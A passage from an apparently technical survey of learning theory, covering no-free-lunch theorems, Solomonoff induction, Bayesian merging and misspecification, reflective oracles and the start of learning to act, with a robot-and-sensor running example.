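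To prove it, pick 2m inputs, make them equally likely, and consider all labelings of them. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of these inputs unseen, and the learner errs on half of the unseen ones when we average over labelings. Its average error is therefore at least 1/4. Some single labeling must give an expected error at least as high as the average. Let p be the probability, for that labeling, that the error reaches 1/8. The error is at most 1 when it does and less than 1/8 when it doesn't, so

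1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8,

which gives p ≥ 1/7. The uniform average appears inside the proof as a way of finding one bad labeling, and the conclusion assumes nothing about how common such labelings are.

The result depends on the order of choices. The learner and the sample size are fixed first, and an opponent then chooses the target, which may depend on both. The probability of 1/7 is over the random draw of examples, since the target stays fixed. "Noiseless" means that a perfect predictor exists, so all of the learner's error is excess error. Another learner that happened to output the right labeling from the start would make no mistakes. The numbers 1/7 and 1/8 come from a crude argument. Random sampling repeats some inputs, and for large m it leaves about 61% of the 2m inputs unseen, so the average error is nearer 30% than 25%.

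*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor (2026)* traces the result to the infinite VC dimension of the class of all labelings. A learner can avoid this problem by considering fewer labelings, but it may then exclude the true one. Ebtekar and colleagues write that theory can guarantee either that a learner's error on new data is close to its error on the sample or that its error on the sample is low, but not both.

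### Why learning to learn does not escape

The theorems also apply to a self-improving agent that tries to learn from experience which learning method suits its world. A program that rewrites itself is still a single policy, however many levels of rewriting it has. *The frame problem in quantitative practice (2026)* makes the same point about procedures for deciding whether a statistical model is adequate. Such a procedure has its own finite list of things to check, and so "inherits the original problem one level up".

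Without assumptions, solving many problems does not reveal what the next one will be like. Suppose the robot works in ten buildings, each with its own assignment of F or R to the four conditions. It has fully learned the first nine, and following was right everywhere. The tenth building can still have any of the 16 assignments, and if all possibilities are counted equally, each assignment is as likely as before. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by treating the building's number as an input and its whole assignment as the label. Learning across buildings is then an ordinary learning problem with 16 labels, so the first count applies to it.

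The same argument applies to natural selection. In a hypothetical unlimited population, each creature is born with a fixed response to every possible input. The creatures receive one input each day, and only those with the right response survive. If the original population contains every set of responses equally often, the survivors of the first three days do no better on a new input on the fourth day than the original population would have. Selection has removed the creatures that responded wrongly to past inputs, but every response to a new input is still equally common among the survivors. Selection can improve performance on new inputs only if the original population contains some sets of responses more often than others.

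Limits of this kind remain under more realistic assumptions. *When More Data Doesn't Help (2026)* studies learners that use data from many related tasks to do well on one target task. A learner that is also told how well each task's data carries over to the target can learn at a certain rate. The paper proves that no learner given only the data can match that rate in every case, no matter how many examples each task supplies.

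A self-modifying agent starts with an inductive bias, a tendency to extrapolate in some ways and not others. It can change its learning rule many times as it gains experience, and the later rules may be far better than the first, but only in worlds where its initial way of judging rules happens to work.

### How much the uniform average proves

Counting all worlds equally amounts to assuming that a fair coin toss determined the result for each condition. The tosses are independent, so the results the robot has seen, however many, give no information about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described this as a universe in which learning is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, observe that under this assumption, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be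 green tomorrow as blue.

A modest change of weights is enough to make learning useful. Suppose half of the weight is split equally between two worlds, "follow everywhere" and "reverse everywhere", and the other half is spread evenly over all 16. After the robot has seen F in two conditions, the probability of F in each of the others is 5/6. If the two results disagree, any robot can only guess. Averaged over all worlds with these weights, a robot that continues the pattern errs in 25% of unseen conditions, compared with 75% for one that expects the opposite.

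Weighting functions unequally does not always help. Wolpert and Macready show that if the value at each point is drawn independently from the same distribution, all search methods perform equally well on average, even when good values are rare. They also argue that a problem's structure justifies a method only if someone knows that structure and builds it into the method. In a second theorem, they average over every possible distribution over functions instead of over the functions themselves. All methods tie again, which Wolpert takes to show that the uniform distribution is typical. This adds little, because weighting all distributions equally and averaging them gives the uniform distribution, so the second theorem contains the assumption of the first. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that whoever proposes the uniform distribution must justify it, and that it's unclear what a probability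 distribution over possible worlds would describe.

"The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning" replaces Wolpert's conclusion with a weaker one that doesn't assume a uniform distribution over possible situations: for every learner, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. The textbook no-free-lunch theorem is an instance of this. The weaker conclusion rules out a universal learner, but it does not make all learners equivalent. The paper also argues that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model class that a person supplies. Relative to any such class, minimising error on the sample has a justification that maximising it lacks. This defence covers less for a self-modifying agent. If the agent uses data to pick its own model class, that choice is part of the learner, and nobody outside has supplied the assumption.

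Two rules can also have the same average error across all possible worlds even when one has a much larger disadvantage in some worlds than it ever has an advantage in others. Suppose the robot sees one of its four conditions, chosen at random. One rule predicts the same result for the other three conditions, and a contrary rule predicts the opposite. In the two uniform worlds, the first rule is always right and the contrary rule is always wrong. In the eight worlds with one exception, both err half the time on average. In the six evenly split worlds, only one of the other three conditions matches the one seen, so the first rule errs two thirds of the time and the contrary rule one third. Averaged over all 16 worlds, the two rules have exactly the same error rate. With 1,000 conditions the averages are still equal, but the contrary rule's error rate is never more than about 0.1 percentage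 points lower in any world, and it is 100 points higher in the uniform ones.

Even without assigning weights to possible worlds, someone who knew nothing about the world would have good reason to prefer the first rule here. Wolpert and Macready allow for such "head-to-head" differences in search, and Wolpert speculates that they might one day justify cross-validation. The argument depends on the condition being chosen at random, so the protection disappears if an opponent can choose which condition the robot sees.

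The textbook theorem is limited because its bad target spreads probability evenly over many inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation (2025)* notes that the theorem no longer applies when the distribution is known to be uneven enough, as measured by Rényi entropy, and proves a version for that case. If ten equally common conditions make up 99% of the robot's rounds, a hundred rounds will almost certainly include all ten. A robot that memorises those rounds and tosses a coin in any unfamiliar condition will then err in about 0.5% of later rounds, however the conditions are labelled.

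### The case for simplicity

Most worlds have no pattern to find. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that prints it. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one in 2ᶜ of the 2ⁿ binary labelings of n conditions can be compressed by more than c bits. Fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. Weighting all worlds equally therefore puts nearly all the weight on labelings that look like coin tosses.

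Lattimore and Hutter instead weight labelings by the universal prior, which favours those that short programs can produce. Under this prior, they prove that some learner beats chance on a large enough domain when it has seen all but a fixed number of the labels, though they call that result "extremely weak". They also give a more useful bound for a learner that picks the simplest labeling consistent with its sample. If the sample is a random fraction θ of n inputs, and the true labeling takes K bits to describe, the learner mislabels a fraction of at most about 2K/(nθ) of the remaining inputs when θ is small. For a million inputs, a 1,000-bit labeling and a 10% sample, the bound is about 2%, ignoring constants that they estimate at 100 to 500 bits each.

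The bound requires a broad sample. For example, if each of the 16 four-digit binary strings is labeled with its first digit and the learner sees only the eight that begin with 0, the simplest labeling that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. The learner is also uncomputable, so a real program can only approximate it.

Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter have assumed a particular prior and found that some learners do better under it, which the no-free-lunch theorems allow. He is right about the logic, and Lattimore and Hutter accept that simplicity is a bias, but they claim that it favours no particular kind of structure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) similarly defends the bias as an assumption that the world has some structure, without specifying which kind.

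Assuming simplicity helps less with search than with prediction. Suppose exactly one of a million sensor settings works. Specifying which one takes only about 20 bits, so every such function is simple. A learner that labels each untried setting "does not work" is almost always right, but finding the one that works takes about 500,000 tries on average over its possible positions. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter argue in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) that a universal prior still gives some search methods an advantage over others, and they prove upper and lower bounds on the size of that advantage.

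Goldblum and colleagues argue on empirical grounds in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that the problems people care about share much low-complexity structure, and that neural networks have biases well matched to it. On this view, the no-free-lunch theorems are true but describe a mixture of problems that nobody faces. Compression supports the claim that real problems have this structure. If a program can shorten a set of labels by 100 bits, such labels have a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the uniform distribution.

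But past compression guarantees nothing about the next problem, an objection that Ebtekar and colleagues raise. They also ask what the complexity is relative to, since a suitable choice of language can make the description of any given labeling short. Their example is a function on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Both x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit these values, but at 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. Each belongs to a class of 361 functions, so capacity gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

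They argue in reply that most predictors that would beat a given learner are out of reach, because someone would need the answers to write them. This argument does not try to show that the world is simple. Their learner favours programs that are short when they can look up everything the learner's builder knows. On any sequence of data, whatever its source, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of any rival by at most a constant plus the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the builder's records. This guarantee covers only performance relative to rivals, so it allows any amount of error. The guarantee also fails for a learner that must name each binary digit instead of giving probabilities. For any such learner, there is a sequence on which every guess is wrong, while "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time.

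### Learners that succeed for every distribution

Some results seem to contradict this. In *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (1977), Stone studied learners that estimate the probability of a label at a new point by a weighted average of the labels in the sample. He proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, the error of such a learner approaches the Bayes risk for every distribution of inputs and labels, a property statisticians call universal consistency.

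Suppose the reliability of the robot's sensor depends in some unknown way on the brightness of the room, which the robot can measure. After n rounds, the robot looks up the √n past rounds closest in brightness to the present one (100 neighbours after 10,000 rounds) and follows the sensor's reading if the sensor was right in most of them. As n grows, the robot consults more neighbours, which averages out the noise that can keep the single-nearest-neighbour rule above the Bayes risk. The neighbours also make up a smaller share of the data, so their brightness gets closer to that of the present round.

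To see why this is enough, let η be the true probability that following is right at some brightness, and η̂ the robot's estimate. The robot chooses wrongly only if η and η̂ lie on opposite sides of ½. A wrong choice raises the error by |2η − 1|, which is at most 2|η̂ − η| because ½ lies between η and η̂. The excess error is therefore at most twice the average error of the estimate, which goes to zero under Stone's conditions. The theorem assumes nothing about how reliability varies with brightness, but it does require the rounds to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, with the right answer revealed each time. Both requirements may fail for an agent whose actions affect later rounds.

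Stone's theorem and the textbook no-free-lunch theorem are compatible because they fix the distribution and the sample size in different orders. Stone's theorem fixes the distribution and lets the sample grow. The no-free-lunch theorem fixes the sample size first, and the bad distribution can depend on that size. For example, if there are K equally common conditions and no noise, a robot that remembers every condition it has met and tosses a coin in new ones has an expected error of ½(1 − 1/K)ⁿ after n rounds. This error approaches zero as n grows with K fixed, but for any fixed n it is close to ½ when K is large enough.

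| Number of conditions | 1,000 rounds | 20,000 rounds | 400,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30% | 0.002% | practically 0 |
| 40,000 | 49% | 30% | 0.002% |
| 800,000 | 50% | 49% | 30% |

The error goes to zero along each row, but every column includes a world with an error of 30% or more, and a longer table would include one for any number of rounds. Enough rounds will bring the excess error in any one world down to any target level, but no fixed number of rounds is enough for every world. Antos and Lugosi stress that lower bounds of this kind don't describe how error falls on a fixed problem. The error may fall exponentially on every fixed problem, as it does along each row here.

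Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that even a good learner can converge arbitrarily slowly on a fixed problem. For any learner, any Bayes risk R* between 0 and ½, and any sequence of positive numbers εₙ that tends to zero, however slowly, there is one distribution, the same for all sample sizes, on which the learner's error exceeds R* + εₙ for infinitely many n. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) restate the bound with a ceiling of ½, the error of a coin toss.

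A single distribution can stay hard to learn even without noise. Suppose there are infinitely many conditions, and condition j has probability 1/log₂(j + 1) − 1/log₂(j + 2). These probabilities add up to 1, and the n most common conditions leave out a total of 1/log₂(n + 2). The robot can meet at most n conditions in n rounds, so the conditions it hasn't met have at least that much total probability, which is about 5% after a million rounds and 2.5% after a trillion. To halve this minimum, the robot must square the number of rounds.

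Averaged over all labelings, any learner's error on inputs it has not seen equals half their total probability, at every sample size. On any single labeling, that error is at most their total probability. Every learner, including a program that rewrites itself, therefore has at least one labeling on which its error is close to half that probability, or higher, at infinitely many sample sizes. This labeling depends on the learner. The robot that memorises the labels it has seen and tosses a coin for the rest still converges to zero error on such a labeling, but no rewriting rule can guarantee a faster rate on every labeling.

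## Bayesian and universal prediction of noisy sequences

No learner can guarantee a rate of learning in every world, but a learner can be designed to learn faster in some worlds than in others. A Bayesian predictor does this through the prior weight it gives each candidate world. If the true world has positive weight, the logarithm of one over that weight limits the predictor's total excess error, however noisy the world is. The predictor takes no actions, so its forecasts do not affect what happens next.

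### From prior weights to a bound on error

Take a finite or countable class of distributions over sequences of symbols, and give each member ν a positive weight w(ν), so that the weights add up to 1. The Bayesian mixture ξ gives the sequence x₁…xₙ the probability

ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w(ν) ν(x₁…xₙ),

where the sum runs over the class. Its forecast for the next symbol is the probability of the extended sequence divided by the probability of the sequence so far. This equals a weighted average of the members' own forecasts. Each new symbol raises the weight of the members that gave it a higher probability than the mixture did, and lowers the weight of the rest. The robot that was unsure of its wiring made its forecasts in this way.

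Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that such forecasts converge quickly for binary sequences, and Hutter (2003), in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives the result for any finite alphabet and any countable class. Suppose the true distribution μ is in the class. No term in the sum is negative, so the mixture gives every sequence at least w(μ) times its true probability, a property called dominance. Taking logarithms,

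ln [μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ)] ≤ ln [1/w(μ)]

for every sequence. The probability of a sequence is the product of its next-symbol probabilities, so the left side is a sum with one term per step. The expected value of each term is the relative entropy between the true next-symbol probabilities and the forecast. The total expected relative entropy is therefore at most ln [1/w(μ)], at any length n.

Relative entropy is in turn at least as large as the squared error. For two symbols, let y be the true probability of a 1 and z the forecast. The squared error, summed over both symbols, is 2(y − z)². As z changes, the relative entropy minus the squared error has slope

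(z − y)[1/(z(1 − z)) − 4].

Since z(1 − z) is at most ¼, the bracket is never negative. The difference therefore falls to zero at z = y and rises after that, so it is never negative either. The same inequality holds for larger alphabets. The mixture's expected squared error, summed over all time, is at most ln [1/w(μ)].

If the true distribution has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total is at most 100 ln 2, or about 69.3. A forecast that misses the true probability of some symbol by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such misses is at most about 6,900. With only two symbols, both probabilities are off by the same amount, which halves the limit to about 3,500. The proof does not require the process to be stationary or the symbols to be independent.

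Halving a weight adds only 0.69 to the bound, so even with a million equally weighted candidates the bound is only 13.8. But the bound limits how many large misses there will be, not when they will occur. If the true world behaves exactly like a simpler candidate for its first billion symbols, the misses can come after that. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a predictor has finished learning just because it has done well for a long time.

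### Errors when the noise never stops

Suppose the predictor must now name each symbol, and picks the one with the highest probability under the mixture. Without noise, each mistake means that the mixture gave the true symbol a probability of at most ½, so each mistake at least halves the mixture's probability for the whole sequence. By dominance, that probability never falls below w(μ), so if w(μ) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the predictor can make at most 100 mistakes.

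In a noisy world even the informed predictor, which knows μ, may go on making errors forever. Write E(μ) for its expected number of errors in n steps, E(ξ) for the mixture's, and S for the mixture's expected total squared error. Hutter's bound is

E(ξ) − E(μ) ≤ S + √(4E(μ)S + S²).

When E(μ) is large, the right side grows as the square root of E(μ). The table applies the bound to a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a source on which the informed predictor errs 20% of the time.

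| Steps | Errors by the informed predictor | Most extra errors by the mixture | Extra errors per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 817 | 8.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 7,516 | 0.75% |
| 100,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 74,535 | 0.075% |

Consistency in a noisy environment means only that the extra errors per step tend to zero. Total errors still grow without limit, and the extra errors may too.

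The square-root bound is often loose. If the robot's reading is right 80% of the time in every round, the mixture chooses the wrong door only when its forecast is off by at least 0.3, which adds at least 0.18 to the squared error. This happens at most 385 times on average, and each wrong choice raises the chance of an error by 0.6, so the expected number of extra errors is at most about 231, however long the robot runs. Extra errors can grow like the square root only if many rounds have true odds close to even, where a tiny misjudgement can flip the choice but adds little to the chance of an error. Hutter shows that the general bound cannot be improved for every class.

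In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter proves a similar bound for any loss between 0 and 1, with total relative entropy in place of S. Suppose taking an umbrella incurs a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while taking sunglasses incurs a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. The informed predictor takes the umbrella whenever the probability of rain exceeds 12.5%. The mixture applies the same threshold to its own forecast, and if the informed predictor's total loss grows without limit, the ratio of the mixture's total loss to the informed predictor's tends to 1. Hutter (2001) points out in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* that the loss table may even change from step to step or depend on the history. However, the predictor's choice of umbrella or sunglasses must not affect the weather.

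### Weighting worlds by the length of their programs

These results require the true distribution to be in the class. In 1964, Solomonoff proposed including every computable distribution and giving each a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. A distribution that takes 100 bits to describe therefore gets a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With this method, called Solomonoff induction, the bound on total squared error becomes K ln 2, where K is the complexity of the true distribution.

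*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), citing a 2015 analysis by Leike and Hutter, notes that a bad choice of programming language can make the bounds arbitrarily large. For example, a language might require a million-bit prefix before every program except one. This would add about 693,000 to the bound for every world except the one that program describes. The predictions would still converge, but perhaps not within the lifetime of any machine.

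Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that simplicity explains the method's success, because convergence follows from dominance and any positive weights give dominance. He is right about the limit, but the size of the bound depends only on the weights, and that size matters to a finite agent. Sterkenburg also questions the assumption that nature is computable, which he considers hard to evaluate. Hutter defends it on the grounds that all valid physical theories can be computed to any desired precision.

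### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger kind of convergence in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Their theorem assumes that any event with probability zero under a forecaster's distribution P also has probability zero under the true distribution Q, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability 1 under Q, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any future event, conditional on the history, shrinks to zero as the history grows. The event can concern the next symbol or the entire infinite future.

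A mixture that gives Q positive weight dominates Q, so it meets the absolute continuity condition. If two forecasters both use such mixtures, each merges with the truth and therefore with the other, even if one initially gave Q a weight of one half and the other one in a billion. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for merging.

Forecasts of the next symbol can become accurate even when forecasts of the infinite future do not. Suppose a forecaster starts by considering every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 0.7 if that is the true bias. But it always gives probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency is exactly 0.7, whose true probability is 1, so its forecasts of the infinite future never merge with the truth.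 Its total excess log loss grows without limit, but only logarithmically in n, reaching about 6.3 nats after a million tosses.

Merging also concerns differences between forecast and true probabilities, and their ratio can be far from 1 even when the difference is tiny. In an example of Hutter's, the true probability of a 1 at step t is 1/(2t³), and the only alternative in the class gives 1/(2t²). With positive probability no 1 ever appears, and the evidence then never rules out the alternative. If the two began with equal weights and no 1 has appeared, the mixture's forecast at step 1,000 is about 440 times the true probability. The difference is only about two in ten million, which hardly matters for most purposes but would matter to someone pricing insurance against a very rare disaster.

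### Priors that lead away from the truth

When independent draws have finitely many possible outcomes, Bayesian estimates converge to the truth if the prior puts some weight on every neighborhood of it, however small. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986) that this can fail when the unknown has infinitely many dimensions. In their main example, someone repeatedly measures a quantity with errors from an unknown symmetric distribution, and estimates the quantity using a standard prior over error distributions. For some smooth error distributions, the estimate keeps moving between two wrong values instead of settling on the true one.

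A simpler construction shows how the evidence can mislead. A machine prints positive whole numbers independently, with probability 1/[j(j + 1)] for each number j, so 1 has probability ½ and 2 has probability 1/6. For each k, the class contains a good candidate that matches the machine except that it leaves out all numbers above k and scales up the remaining probabilities. As k grows, these candidates get arbitrarily close to the true distribution. The class also contains a bad rival that swaps the probabilities of 1 and 2. The rival has half the prior weight, and the k-th good candidate has weight proportional to 2 to the power −k².

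After n numbers, the largest so far is typically around n, which rules out every good candidate with a lower cutoff. The combined weight of the remaining good candidates is then roughly 2 to the power −n². The rival assigns the data a lower probability than the truth does, but only by a factor of about 3 to the power n/3. By n = 10 the rival has far more posterior weight than the remaining good candidates combined, and its share of the posterior tends to 1. The predictor's probability for a 1 therefore tends to a sixth, although half of the numbers on the printout are 1s.

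This does not contradict the Solomonoff–Hutter bound, because the prior gives the true distribution no weight. Lorraine Schwartz showed in 1965 that, for independent draws, the posterior converges in a suitable sense if the prior puts positive weight on distributions within every positive distance of the truth, measured by relative entropy. The good candidates here are not close to the truth in this sense, because each gives probability zero to something the machine will eventually do, which makes its relative entropy from the truth infinite. An agent whose class only approximates its world should therefore give some probability to everything that could happen.

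### When the class leaves out the true environment

A real agent's class will usually omit the true distribution and may contain nothing very close to it. Even then, on any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any member by at most the logarithm of one over that member's weight. Sterkenburg derives this from dominance alone, without assuming a true distribution. So if the best member has a relative entropy of δ per step from the truth, the mixture's average excess log loss is at most δ plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. The δ is the class term from the accounting of excess error, and no amount of data removes it. Hutter notes that if a member's total divergence from the truth over all time is at most some constant c, the original bound still holds with c added.

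In 1966 Robert Berk described how, for independent draws and under mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the members of the model class with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Suppose the robot's sensor is right 80% of the time, but its program considers only 60% and 95%. The robot becomes certain of 60%, even though 95% is numerically closer to 80%, because the relative entropy from the truth is 0.092 nats for 60% and 0.140 nats for 95%. The value for 95% is larger because that hypothesis gives errors a probability of only 5%, while they occur 20% of the time.

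This does no harm when the robot only has to choose a door, since it would follow the reading under either figure. Suppose it can also decline to choose and take a sure reward of 0.7. Following the reading earns 0.8 on average, but the robot expects 0.6, so it declines and loses an average of 0.1 in every round, forever. Its records show that the reading is right 80% of the time, but a program that only reweights two candidates cannot use that discrepancy. To do so, it would have to add a candidate, which is a self-modification.

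If two models in the class are equally close to the true distribution, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but one model gives heads a probability of ¼ and the other ¾. If the models start with equal weight, the odds in favor of the second are 3 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 60% chance that these numbers differ by at least 50, which gives odds of more than 10²³ to 1 for one of the models. The lead between heads and tails changes sides infinitely often, so the predictor keeps switching between near-certainty in one wrong model and near-certainty in the other.

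A constant half-and-half average of the two candidates would have forecast the coin perfectly. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found a damaging version of this effect in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017). They fitted linear models that assume equal noise everywhere to simulated data in which about half of the points had no noise. A simple model in the class made the best predictions, yet as the sample grew, the posterior shifted toward worse and more complex models. An average of many bad models can have a lower log loss than any single model, and Bayes' rule gives the bad models more weight because they contribute to that average.

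Their remedy raises each likelihood to a power below 1, called the learning rate, and chooses that rate from the data. With a rate of 0.01, a lead of 50 heads gives odds of only 1.7 to 1, and the forecast for heads is 57% instead of 75%. When the class does contain the truth, the predictor needs 100 times as much evidence at this rate to reach a given level of confidence. The method is designed to lower the rate only when the data show that the standard rule is failing.

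### Why no machine can run the universal mixture

Solomonoff's class is large enough to avoid most of these problems, but no program can compute its forecasts. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument works like Lattimore and Hutter's hostile environment. For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor and always print a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most ½, so the predictor never learns the sequence. The universal mixture learns every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable.

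Solomonoff and Leonid Levin enlarged the class to include programs that may stop producing output. A machine can list all of these programs, but it cannot list exactly those that go on forever. It can also approximate, from below, the probability that the enlarged mixture gives to any sequence. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and a ratio of two rising approximations can rise or fall. A machine can therefore produce estimates that converge to the forecast, but it cannot determine how far off the current estimate is. Sterkenburg argues that this leaves no usable method. Someone who must bet today has to stop the approximation at some point, and if a program decides when to stop, the procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it.

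In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) showed that a computable predictor able to learn all sequences of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. Here a predictor names each symbol, and it has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any such predictor, a program that outputs the opposite of each of its guesses is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor, so every predictor fails on some sequence about as simple as itself.

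Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly more complex than n can learn to predict every sequence that a program of at most n bits can produce. The predictor stores the number h of such programs that produce output forever. At each step it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough symbols, then predicts the next symbol from one that agrees with the data so far. The proof gives no general way to compute h. Legg also proved that, beyond a moderate complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from establishing which algorithms are such powerful predictors.

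For a program that rewrites itself, the limit in Legg's theorem depends on the complexity of the first version. If that version has 10,000 bits, there is a sequence with a complexity of about 10,000 bits that neither it nor any successor it would write while processing that sequence can learn to predict. A simple predictor can still learn many sequences far more complex than itself, such as any that eventually repeats, but it cannot learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

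Practical systems approximate the mixture, and their error guarantee weakens as the true world's weight in the mixture falls. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study a predictor whose expected log loss, on data drawn from the mixture, exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. If the true world has weight w, the predictor's total squared error is at most about 1.1 × [log₂(1/w) + η/w]. With η = 0.001, this bound is about 12 for a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and more than 10²⁷ for a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

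The second figure reflects a real weakness. Suppose the mixture gives some opening sequence a probability of one in a million. If a predictor tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 symbols after that opening, it adds at most 0.001 bits to its expected loss, but adds 500 to its squared error in a deterministic world that always begins that way. Li and Teng prove that the term η/w is unavoidable for infinitely many computable worlds, although the penalty is only of order η when averaged over worlds according to their weights. They suggest that this difference helps explain why language models do well on broad benchmarks and badly in rare settings.

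Speed is a further obstacle. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows how to predict sequences efficiently in Solomonoff's manner, assuming that an efficient program can estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit. That is a strong assumption. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed in 2020 that this task is mildly hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist, and modern cryptography depends on such functions. If they exist, a short secret key can be stretched into a long string that no efficient predictor can tell from coin tosses. The irreducible error on that string is zero for someone who knows the key, but an efficient learner without it will be wrong about half the time.

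### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

An agent inside its world faces a version of Putnam's problem even with unlimited computing power, because its environment may contain other agents that are predicting it, as when one AIXI meets another. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains much by changing strategy alone, if their priors contain a "grain of truth". This means that each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

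It is easy to find a small class of strategies that contains a best response to any belief over that class. One example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is the class of strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The class of all computable strategies is much richer, but a best response to a mixture over it may not be computable, so each player's strategy may fall outside the class the other player considers.

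In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution called the reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers whether the probability that a given randomised program outputs 1 is above or below p, even if that program consults the same oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite. Any fixed answer would be false, but if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and either answer is allowed. For programs that would never halt, the oracle also divides the missing probability between the two outputs, so that every program defines a proper distribution.

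Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used such an oracle to build a class of environments that can contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their own solution uses a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to suitable beliefs over the class. John Nachbar had proved that no class can meet several natural conditions together. His result does not rule out their class, because it fails the condition that every randomised strategy must have a deterministic stand-in.

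The noise in a sequence can come from another learner, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two very short-sighted Bayesian players who know the game end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. Each then faces an irreducible error of about one half in predicting the other, who would exploit any pattern.

An agent can also be uncertain about its own future actions. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* hold beliefs over whole universes that include them, and predict their own actions along with their percepts. With a reflective oracle, the class of universes contains a grain of truth, so these joint predictions converge. An agent's choices then also count as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can cooperate because it expects the copy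 to make the same choice.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that an agent can learn part of its world without modeling all of it. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. The true source is outside Solomonoff's class, and the ordinary universal mixture can fail to learn even the repetition. Kusum's predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class, which also contains any hypothesis computable from its forecasts. One such hypothesis follows the repetition rule on the second bit of each pair and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The two differ only on the repeated bits, so dominance limits the predictor's total log loss on those bits. If the rule takes 50 bits to state, the limit is about 35 nats plus a constant, whatever the other bits are.

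These results require a reflective oracle, which no ordinary computer has. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a machine can approximate their answers, but it cannot determine how good the approximation is. This again raises the problem of when to stop. The game results also require all players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they consider it more reasonable for one agent predicting itself, or perhaps for members of a common culture.

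## Learning to act optimally in an unknown environment

An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so it can learn to predict those results perfectly and still miss a better action. This problem doesn't arise in sequence prediction, where the predictor observes the next symbol regardless of its forecast.

Suppose the robot's two doors now lead to dispensers, and the robot sees a payment only from the door it opens. The robot knows that the left dispenser pays 1 with probability 50% each round. The right one pays 1 with probability either 80% or 20%, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. Each payment from the right dispenser multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each failure to pay divides them by four. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the policy with the highest expected value opens the right door until failures outnumber payments by three,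 and then opens the left door forever.

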